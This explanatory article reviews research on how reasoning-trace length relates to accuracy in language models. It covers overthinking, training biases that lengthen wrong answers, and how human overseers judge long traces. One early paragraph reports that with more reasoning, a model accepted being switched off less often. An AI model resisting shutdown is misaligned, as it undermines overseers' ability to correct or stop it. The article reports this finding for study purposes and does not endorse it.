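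A variant of the counting task imitated famous puzzles. In one question, models were told the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. They started on the complicated solution to the birthday paradox. Adding distractions to these questions tended to *raise* accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because it made the resemblance to the famous puzzle less obvious.

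In the grades task, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to base its predictions less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. In the controlled version of the logic grids, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning budget grew. In the natural version, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for all three models that the paper examines in detail.

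Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. These questions have no correct answer, but the results show that a reasoning budget can change the content of a reply as well as its accuracy.

The experiments show that extra reasoning can cause errors, but not that it usually does. The researchers designed the tasks to trigger the problem, found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

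### Right answers that the model later loses

Changing the budget changes the whole trace, so it can't show whether a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) followed individual traces. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks. After every step, they added a sentence announcing that the answer was now clear, which forced the model to answer. They compared each forced answer with the answer key.

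Suppose the right answer is 15, and a model forced to answer after each of four steps gives 12, 15, 15 and 18. The model could have answered correctly after the second step, but it ended up wrong. Overthinking means reasoning past the point where it helps, and the paper calls this case *harmful overthinking*. If the last answer had still been 15, the extra steps would have been only wasteful, or *verbose*.

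The table shows results for two text-only models on GPQA science questions and problems from the 2025 AIME. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the model reached a right answer but did not keep it.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stop at first right answer | Right, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
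| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Overall, full reasoning traces beat no reasoning by 19 to 33 points, but they also lost many right answers. On questions with images, the losses ranged from about 4% to 8% on a set of school science diagrams and reached 23% for one model on harder mathematics.

These rates probably overstate how often a model had worked out the answer. A trace on GPQA has well over a hundred steps, and each forced answer is another chance to pick the right option among four. A model that switches between options will sometimes give the right one by luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. In the image tests, the rate was higher on open questions (24%) than on multiple choice (11%), the opposite of what lucky guesses would produce.

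A product couldn't reproduce the "stop at first right answer" column, because only the answer key shows when to stop. Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that needs no key, which stops the model once its forced answer has stayed the same for five steps. On the image tests, this cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Models sometimes go from right to wrong and back to right, so stopping early can leave them with a wrong answer they would have corrected.

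An AI judge sorted 4,842 traces in which a model lost a right answer on the image tests. Most involved a misread image or a faulty inference, and arithmetic slips caused few of the losses. In one trace, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

### Abandoned attempts and repeated work

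If length isn't what ruins a long trace, something in the text might be. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked at attempts that a model starts and then gives up. They had an AI model draw each trace as a diagram of steps and mark the steps in abandoned branches. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of steps so marked:

$$\mathrm{FSF} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

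A trace with 16 steps, 4 of them on a route the model later dropped, has a fraction of 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model dropped the route, so a trace can have a fraction of zero and still end in a wrong answer.

The researchers collected 16 traces per question from ten models and compared only traces on the same question. Shorter traces were usually more accurate, but the failed-step fraction was more consistently linked to accuracy, with a significant link for every model in both mathematics and science. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each AIME problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick.

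Feng and colleagues describe that selection test as causal evidence, which overstates it, because choosing among finished traces changes which answer the user gets but not how the model reached it. Their second test does intervene in the reasoning. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers and cut each one off just after an abandoned branch. They also made a version without the branch and another that replaced it with a short summary. The model then continued from each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

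| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy in every row. The models had already abandoned these branches, but the text left behind made a correct answer less likely.

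The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Every trace in the test had gone wrong, so going back to an earlier point would probably help even if the removed text were harmless, because it gives the model another chance. The researchers didn't remove equally long stretches of ordinary reasoning for comparison. The test also doesn't show that exploring dead ends is a bad idea in general, since a model may need to try several routes to find one that works.

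Repetition is another warning sign. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt each of 30 AIME problems 32 times and sorted the traces into five groups by length. They counted numbers that the model had worked out three or more times. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 such repeats per 100 words, compared with 4.9 in right traces. The gap held in every group except the longest. Wrong traces also contradicted themselves somewhat more often than right traces of similar length.

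An overseer who reads a trace could look for these patterns, which carry information that length alone doesn't. But the comparison matches traces only by length. Wrong traces may come from harder problems, which may require more recalculation, so the recalculation may not cause the errors.

### How training can lengthen wrong answers

Some of the length of wrong answers comes from the division by length in GRPO, the training algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has a model make several attempts at each problem and scores them against each other. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, training tries to increase this quantity:

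$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of attempts, $|o_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens, and $r_i$ is its reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $A_i$ is the attempt's *advantage*, which is positive if it did better than the average attempt and negative if it did worse. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model made the attempt, and it starts at 1.

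The trouble comes from dividing by $|o_i|$. Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets two right. The right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000, the penalty per token, before dividing by $G$, is

$$\frac{-1}{500} = -0.002 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-1}{5000} = -0.0002.$$

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long one, which encourages longer wrong answers. When answers are right, each token of a short answer gets a larger reward, which encourages brevity.

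Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. It drops the division by length, so that every token in the two wrong answers gets the same penalty. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The researchers trained a small model with each version. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after improvement slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, they levelled off, and wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter.

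*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis. It also found, using a related training method, that models trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that the formula caused part of the growth in trace length during training, which developers often took as a sign that models were learning to reason more carefully. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source versions of PPO, another training algorithm. It is unclear how much the division affects commercial models, because their makers publish little about such details. The division can't fully explain why long traces predict errors, since Devic and colleagues found length about equally informative without it.

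Later methods try to correct the reasoning itself. Lee and colleagues developed one called DASH, which uses the answers a model proposes partway through a trace. It rewards stretches of text that lead to a right answer and penalizes stretches that lead away from one. If a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, DASH rewards the first part of the trace and penalizes the rest.

Researchers trained a small model with several methods and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO reached 56.95%, Dr. GRPO 58.13%, and Dr. GRPO with DASH 59.45%, although DASH lowered the score on one benchmark by 2.8 points. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO left the average length almost unchanged but cut abandoned approaches by 41%. A simpler method that gave a bonus for short right answers scored 56.88%, no better than plain GRPO. In this experiment, changing how the model used its tokens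 gave higher accuracy than rewarding it for using fewer.

### Does a long trace mean that the problem needed more work?

An overseer who knows that a long trace doesn't guarantee a right answer may still assume that the question required a lot of work. That assumption is hard to test on ordinary questions, because nobody knows exactly how much work they require. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes, where the required work can be counted.

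A* is a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest path by exploring the squares that look most promising, given the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. The researchers measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, recorded every operation in a text trace, and trained a model from scratch to produce the trace followed by the path. A model that had learned the procedure would write longer traces for mazes that need more searching.

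On new mazes of the type it had trained on, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the work required. The researchers then gave it 100 grids with no walls, the easiest problems possible. It solved five, and some of its traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a solution. On mazes from other generators, length was only loosely related to difficulty, and for one type it was not related at all.

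The paper concludes that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs. An empty grid is a trivial problem, but this model's training data contained none.

That conclusion may not extend to commercial reasoning models. The maze model had about 380 million parameters, learned only by copying search records, and was never rewarded for solving problems. In Arthur's study of short puzzles, much larger models wrote longer traces on the questions that took people longer. Still, the maze experiment shows that length doesn't directly measure how much work a problem needs. A very long trace on a simple request can mean that the request is unlike anything the model has practised, and the maze model failed most often on such unfamiliar problems.

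## Why more reasoning can raise accuracy while long traces predict errors

More reasoning can make a model more accurate even though its longest traces end in wrong answers more often than its shortest. Althoubi found both patterns when testing two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with reasoning switched on and off. Turning reasoning on cut the average share of problems on which the models failed most of their attempts from 37% to 14%. Yet on MATH-500, longer answers were more often wrong in both modes.

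Both findings can hold because sorting answers by length compares different questions. Long traces come mostly from hard questions, which the model gets wrong more often however much it reasons. Difficulty is a *common cause* of long traces and errors, so the two tend to occur together even if neither causes the other.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Raising its reasoning budget increases accuracy from 90% to 94% on the easy questions and from 30% to 50% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. At the high budget, the model produces long traces for 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Among questions of equal difficulty, long and short traces are equally likely to end in a correct answer.

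The table shows the expected results at the high budget.

| Question and trace | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short | 40 | 37.6 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Hard, short | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| **All short** | **50** | **42.6** | **7.4** | **85.2%** |
| Easy, long | 10 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 94% |
| Hard, long | 40 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50% |
| **All long** | **50** | **29.4** | **20.6** | **58.8%** |

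Answers with long traces are 26.4 percentage points less accurate, although the extra reasoning did no harm anywhere and helped most on the questions that got long traces. At the low budget, the model would have answered 21 of those 50 questions correctly (42%), and the higher budget added almost 17 points. On the other 50, it added about 7 points. An overseer who saw the table and cut the budget to avoid long traces would lose 12 correct answers per hundred questions.

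The size of the gap depends on two differences:

$$\text{gap} = (a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}})\,(h_{\text{long}} - h_{\text{short}}) = (0.94 - 0.50)(0.80 - 0.20) = 0.264$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy on easy or hard questions, and $h$ is the share of hard questions among the long or short traces. If the higher budget had raised accuracy on hard questions to 94%, the gap would have disappeared. A budget that raises accuracy on hard questions, but not to the level of easy ones, only narrows the gap.

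### How much a single long trace should lower confidence

Suppose the overseer sees one answer with a long trace and can't judge how hard the question was. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the long trace counts as evidence. It compares how often right answers have long traces with how often wrong answers do:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{long}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{long}\mid\text{wrong})} = \frac{29.4/72}{20.6/28} \approx \frac{0.4083}{0.7357} \approx 0.555$$

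The ratio of about 0.56 means long traces are a little more than half as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If the ratio were 1, length would be no evidence of whether an answer is right.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of a right answer by this ratio. The odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so an accuracy of 72% gives odds of 72 to 28:

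$$\frac{72}{28}\times 0.555 \approx 1.43, \qquad \frac{1.43}{1+1.43} \approx 0.588$$

Confidence should therefore fall from 72% to 58.8%, which matches the table. For a short trace, the ratio is about 2.24, so confidence should rise to 85.2%.

If an overseer already knows that a question is hard, a long trace should not change their 50% estimate that the answer is right. On hard questions, 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers have long traces, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Using the ratio of 0.56 instead would count the difficulty twice and give an estimate of 36%, which is 14 points too low.

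The example's invented numbers are roughly in line with measured ones. They give length an AUROC of 0.66, toward the lower end of the range that Devic and colleagues measured for one model across ten datasets.

### Choosing which answers to check

On average, 28 of the 100 answers are wrong. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 50 of the 100 and corrects every error found.

| Answers checked | Errors caught | Right answers after review |
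|---|---|---|
| The 50 with long traces | 20.6 | 92.6 |
| 50 at random | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| The 50 with short traces | 7.4 | 79.4 |

A reviewer who takes a long trace as a sign of careful work will check the short traces and accept the long ones. This reviewer will catch about a third as many errors as one who checks the long traces, and fewer than one who picks traces at random.

Hard answers usually take longer to check, but in this example a reviewer still catches more errors per hour by checking answers with long traces. This stops being true if a hard answer takes more than about eight times as long to check as an easy one.

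### When long traces are a good sign

Long traces can instead predict correct answers if the model gives up early on some hard questions. Suppose the easy questions are unchanged, but the model quits on 20 of the 50 hard ones after a short trace and gets only 2 of them right. It writes long traces for the other 30 and gets 23 right. Overall accuracy is still 72%.

There are now 40 answers with long traces, of which 32.4 are right (81%), and 60 with short traces, of which 39.6 are right (66%). Right answers are 1.66 times as likely as wrong ones to have long traces (the likelihood ratio), so a long trace should raise confidence in an answer. A reviewer who can check 50 answers catches 17 errors by checking only those with short traces, but 11 by checking all 40 with long traces first and then 10 with short ones.

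Something similar may explain why longer traces went with slightly better causal diagrams in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*. An overseer can't tell from length alone whether longer traces go with better or worse answers. To find out, they need a sample of checked answers from the same model on the same kind of task.

### Do models reason longer on questions that people find hard?

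The difficulty explanation holds only if harder questions get longer traces. To test this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model. Several have used the time people take to answer.

In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people and counted the models' tokens, as MIT News reports in *The cost of thinking*. Within individual problem types, the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and human response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. Across the types, it was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the grid puzzles took the most of both.

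Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that such correlations don't show that models do more work because a problem needs it. When they varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, including a condition with no trace at all, accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones. They suspect that models learned to write more on problems that look hard, because their training data paired such problems with longer demonstrations.

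Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran two gpt-oss models at three effort levels on six of the same tasks. The correlation with human times across tasks was about 0.89 at every level. They take this as evidence that the models learned during training how to divide their effort between problems. It is a weak test, though, because the effort setting hardly changed trace length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere. Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic is more convincing. The harder version, such as one with more digits or more numbers to add, got longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. This makes it less likely that the models write a fixed amount for each type of problem.

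An overseer doesn't need this dispute settled, because even if a model has only learned to write more about hard-looking questions, a long trace still indicates such a question. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, makes the same point about content moderation. Davidson also has unusually good evidence that difficulty itself lengthens traces, having controlled the difficulty instead of inferring it from the results. In the study, 1,854 American adults and six models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur and hard when both contain the same one. When the slurs matched, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

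For single decisions, trace length and human response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Length is therefore a much better indicator of which kinds of case are hard than of whether a particular case is. These choices have no correct answer, so Davidson measured agreement with people instead of accuracy. Models chose the same post as the human participant in 75% to 95% of the pairs with the shortest fifth of traces and in 51% to 63% of those with the longest fifth, where chance agreement would be 50%. Davidson suggests using reasoning length to pick cases for human review.

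In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) gave people and models a task with right answers, matching street photographs to directions on a map, and sorted 200 of the problems into thirds by the median time people took. From the quickest third to the slowest, Gemini 3 Pro's traces grew longer and its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% to 50%. People's accuracy fell too, from 83% to 63%. Difficulty is the common cause in these data, since the problems that slowed people down also got longer traces and more wrong answers from the model.

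But the link between trace length and difficulty depends on how developers train the model. When Shin and colleagues trained a small model on the task, its accuracy rose from 34% to 44%, and its traces became short and nearly equal in length at every level of difficulty. An overseer of that model would learn almost nothing about difficulty from trace length.

Arthur's story puzzles add evidence that people and models find the same questions hard. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Higher effort also improved the answers on the hardest third of the puzzles. This matches the worked example, where hard questions produce more errors and also benefit from more reasoning.

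### Why longer attempts at the same question can be worse

Difficulty can't explain why wrong attempts are often longer than right attempts at the same question, since the question doesn't change. This pattern appears mainly on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2026 paper on when reasoning helps, found that accuracy on these questions peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt and fell for attempts that were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on questions that were easy for the model or too hard for it. Feng and colleagues likewise found the link between short traces and right answers mainly on the harder levels of a set of competition math problems, with mixed results on the easier levels.

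Even here, a long trace needn't have caused the error. In another invented case, a model has a 30% chance of finding the right answer in each 1,000 tokens of work and stops as soon as it finds it. If the budget runs out, the model guesses and is right 10% of the time. With a budget of 1,000 tokens it is right 37% of the time, and with 3,000 tokens, 69%. But with the larger budget, the attempts that stop early are always correct, while those that use the full 3,000 tokens are correct only 37% of the time. The long attempts are less accurate because they include only those in which the model hadn't found the answer sooner.

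Real models don't always stop when they reach the right answer, because they can't reliably detect that they have it. The experiments with forced answers found that they sometimes reach it and then abandon it. Some long attempts probably fail because the model kept going, while others fail because it happened not to find the right answer.

### Do habits learned from people carry over?

*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* describes studies in which participants read about someone who spends a lot of time and effort reflecting on a problem, or someone who quickly follows their intuition. Participants rated deliberation as the better approach to complex reasoning tasks.

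Across different problems, though, slower answers are often more likely to be wrong in people too. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, students took an average of 9.3 seconds on simple problems and got 96% right. On complex ones they took 35.2 seconds and got 74% right. This difference doesn't mean that the students should have answered the complex problems faster.

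Comparing a slow accountant with a quick one is different, because both are doing the same job. Wang (2026) made this kind of comparison for both people and models in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, using data that de Varda's group had released. The three tasks were H-ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles; INTUIT, which asks for physical and social judgments about short stories; and Cortes, two-choice questions about how things relate to each other.

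On H-ARC, five reasoning models produced longer traces for problems that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. The relation between time and errors was quite different for people and models. The table converts Wang's estimates into percentages, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

| Task | Time taken by people who succeeded | Length of models' successful traces |
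|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer |

Among attempts at the same H-ARC problem, then, slower ones are more often correct for people and less often correct for models. When Wang pooled attempts across all problems, right and wrong attempts took people about equally long. People who solved a given problem had spent longer on it, but easier problems took less time and were solved more often, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

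One reason for the difference may be that people give up. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts at H-ARC, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of changes halved the link between time and success. A quick wrong answer from a person can mean they barely tried. The models, however, tended to keep writing when they were stuck. Among their H-ARC traces of the same length, the failed ones contained more words expressing doubt than the successful ones.

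Cortes is an exception, but the evidence for this is weak. Each model made only five to eight errors on it, and when Wang analysed people and models together on the questions they shared, the models' failed traces were again longer.

The data also don't identify the participants, so the slower and more successful people may simply have been more diligent or more able. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang's estimates for the models compare different models on the same problem rather than repeated attempts by one model. However, the studies of repeated attempts mostly found a relationship in the same direction.

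Wang proposes an experiment to test whether continuing to reason improves the models' accuracy. The same model would attempt the same problem repeatedly, with a randomly assigned token budget each time, and would have to answer when the budget ran out. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failed traces could be part of a strategy that works on average. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the extra text would be adding little.

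## Laboratory studies of how people judge longer explanations and traces

On mathematics and science problems, the longest reasoning traces tend to contain the most errors, so an overseer who treats length as a sign of care will often be misled. Several experiments offer evidence on whether people treat length this way.

Most of the experiments find that showing people some of an AI system's reasoning makes them accept at least slightly more of its answers. Whether showing them more reasoning raises acceptance further is a separate question. The evidence that it does is mixed, and the best of it concerns explanations, not reasoning traces.

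If a system is usually right, people who accept more of its answers will usually do better. Problems arise when people accept more wrong answers, or grow more confident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

The clearest evidence that length matters comes from Steyvers and colleagues. One of their two main experiments varied length, and its 179 participants each rated their confidence in a model's answers to 40 questions.

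The answers came in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The researchers told the model to use as few words as possible for the short explanations and left that instruction out for the long ones. The shortest length had no explanation, only the answer and the statement of certainty. The table gives the median number of words.

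| Model and questions | Long | Short | Certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

People were more confident after a short explanation than after the bare statement, and still more confident after a long one. The evidence for both increases was strong. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, was over 100 for the step from no explanation to a short one and 25 for the step from short to long.

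The extra text didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Both scores are low partly because the researchers showed each question with every level of stated certainty, regardless of the model's actual confidence, so the wording didn't indicate whether the answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

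These results may not carry over to reasoning traces. The models were older and had no reasoning stage. The researchers had each model choose its answer before explaining it, so the explanations justified a settled answer and lacked the false starts of a trace. The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reasons or the extra words raised confidence.

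### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated certainty had a strong effect on people too, and Steyvers and colleagues used it to look for a remedy. Their rule chooses the wording $s$ from the model's internal confidence $p$, using two thresholds:

$$s = \begin{cases} \text{“not sure”} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“somewhat sure”} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“sure”} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

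With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, for example, an answer with a model confidence of 0.4 would come with "I am not sure".

The researchers simulated this rule using ratings they already had, rather than showing anyone a set of answers that followed it. They dropped the ratings in which the wording didn't match. For the answer with a confidence of 0.4, they would keep the ratings of people who had seen "I am not sure" and discard the rest.

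Calibration and discrimination improved in the remaining ratings, presumably because people follow the wording, which the rule ties to a fairly informative internal signal. The rule can work only as well as that signal does. People might respond differently in a live product, where they would see many matched answers in a row and could learn how reliable "not sure" answers are.

### Showing some reasoning and showing more

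In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) separate the two questions more clearly with an experiment on hiring decisions. They had 752 people play hiring managers with an AI adviser. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions, then judged new candidates from ratings of education and experience. For each candidate, they made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and made a final decision.

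After 20 candidates, the researchers also began showing participants a rating of personality fit, which had the largest influence on the correct decision. They told participants that the AI didn't have this rating, so a sensible participant would now overrule the AI more often.

One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single reason for each recommendation, and one saw three. The table shows how often participants' final decisions agreed with the AI and how much their accuracy improved once they had the third rating.

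| Reasoning shown | Agreement, two ratings | Agreement, three ratings | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants knew more than the AI, a single reason raised agreement by 4 points, and two more added only 0.4. The pattern was less clear in the first phase, where the first reason added 1.3 points, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the next two added 0.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that giving reasoning increased trust, but giving more of it did not.

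They also conclude that this trust made people neglect what they knew, since those who saw reasoning improved less in accuracy from the third rating. That is probably right, but the smaller improvement may overstate the damage. Seeing reasoning had already made these groups slightly more accurate in the first phase, when agreeing with the AI was usually a good idea, so they had less room to improve.

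The "extensive" reasoning in this experiment was still short. The researchers had an AI model condense the raw trace to either three reasons or one. In their published example, the two versions are about 180 and 60 words long, while real traces can run to thousands of words. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how overseers respond to several pages of text.

The text streamed onto the screen at 20 words per second, so the example would have taken about nine seconds to appear in the extensive version and three in the brief one. Participants who saw no reasoning watched a "thinking" animation for as long as the brief text would have taken. Because the extensive text meant a longer wait than the brief text, an effect of waiting could have hidden an effect of the text in the comparison between those two versions.

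Even one sentence of displayed thinking can change people's impression of a chatbot. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had people ask a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Some saw a statement of the chatbot's aims for five seconds before the reply, and those who saw one that stressed expertise described the chatbot as competent and trustworthy. People who saw no thinking described it as unengaging and thought it made little effort. The advice came from the same prompts in every condition. These conversations had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment shows only a change in impressions.

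### Why length might sway some readers and not others

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that the persuasive effect of a message's length depends on how much the reader cares about the topic. Readers with little at stake agreed more with a message when it had more arguments, whether or not the arguments were good. When readers had more at stake, they paid attention to the quality of the arguments, and adding weak ones didn't persuade them. Counting arguments is easier than evaluating them, so people who aren't motivated to evaluate them may rely on the number instead.

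Chen and colleagues say their result contradicts the persuasion research. It contradicts the simple idea that more arguments always persuade more, but it fits the 1984 finding fairly well, because their participants had reasons to pay attention. They earned money for each correct decision and had to commit to a first decision before they saw the AI's. Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues received a flat payment and mostly knew little about the topics, conditions that make people more likely to judge an explanation by its length.

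The two experiments also differed in how easily participants could notice length. Participants who rated explanations saw both long and short ones, while each participant in the hiring experiment saw the same amount of reasoning throughout and could not compare lengths. Chatbot users are closer to the first group because trace length varies from one question to the next.

The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the results. A better test would show each person the same reasons in padded and concise versions, with equal waits, and pay only one group for correct judgments.

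### Do traces make people accept wrong answers?

Unlike those two experiments, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used raw reasoning traces. The researchers wanted people who could follow the reasoning but couldn't easily solve the problems, so they recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgment.

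The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it. The paper reports *false trust*, which is the share of incorrect answers among those a person judged correct.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
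|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. Yet according to the abstract, traces make people accept more answers, correct or not. The first column seems to support this, as acceptance rose from 57.3% to 64.5%.

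The acceptance rate for wrong answers settles the matter. It follows from the other figures, because half of the answers were wrong:

$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{\text{false trust} \times \text{all answers accepted}}{0.5}$$

People accepted wrong answers at about the same rate with traces (0.419 × 0.645 / 0.5 = 54.0%) as without them (0.473 × 0.573 / 0.5 = 54.2%), so the whole increase in acceptance came from right answers.

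Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who see only the answers would accept 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accept (54 of 114) would be wrong. With traces, they would accept 75 right ones and again 54 wrong ones, which lowers that share to 42% (54 of 129). People were still poor judges, accepting more than half of the wrong answers, but the traces seem to have helped them.

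These results are all uncertain because the samples are small. Each condition has only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of 4 or even 7 points could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in accepted right answers is larger, but not much larger, than chance would usually produce. The safest conclusion is that the experiment gives no good evidence that traces increase acceptance of wrong answers, but doesn't rule it out.

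The comparison between the full trace and its summary comes closest to testing the effect of length. Summaries were limited to 250 words, and traces had no limit. With the full trace, people accepted 9 percentage points more of the right answers and 3 points more of the wrong ones. If this difference is real, the longer text made people more likely to accept answers, but mostly right ones. The summaries also left out content, so length alone may not explain the difference.

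The effect of seeing a trace also seemed to depend on whether participants knew the answer. When they said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% without, though this second comparison is based on very few answers. If it holds up, reading a long trace might lead some people to abandon what they already know, much as reading the AI's reasons seems to have done in the hiring experiment.

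### Arguments for and against the answer

The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues produced these arguments by asking a model for reasons why the answer might be correct and then reasons why it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each. They did not tell the model whether the answer was right.

For one integral, the first list set out the calculation, while the second named specific mistakes, such as a sign error in one step that would lead to another of the four options. A reader who can't solve the whole problem can still check a step like that.

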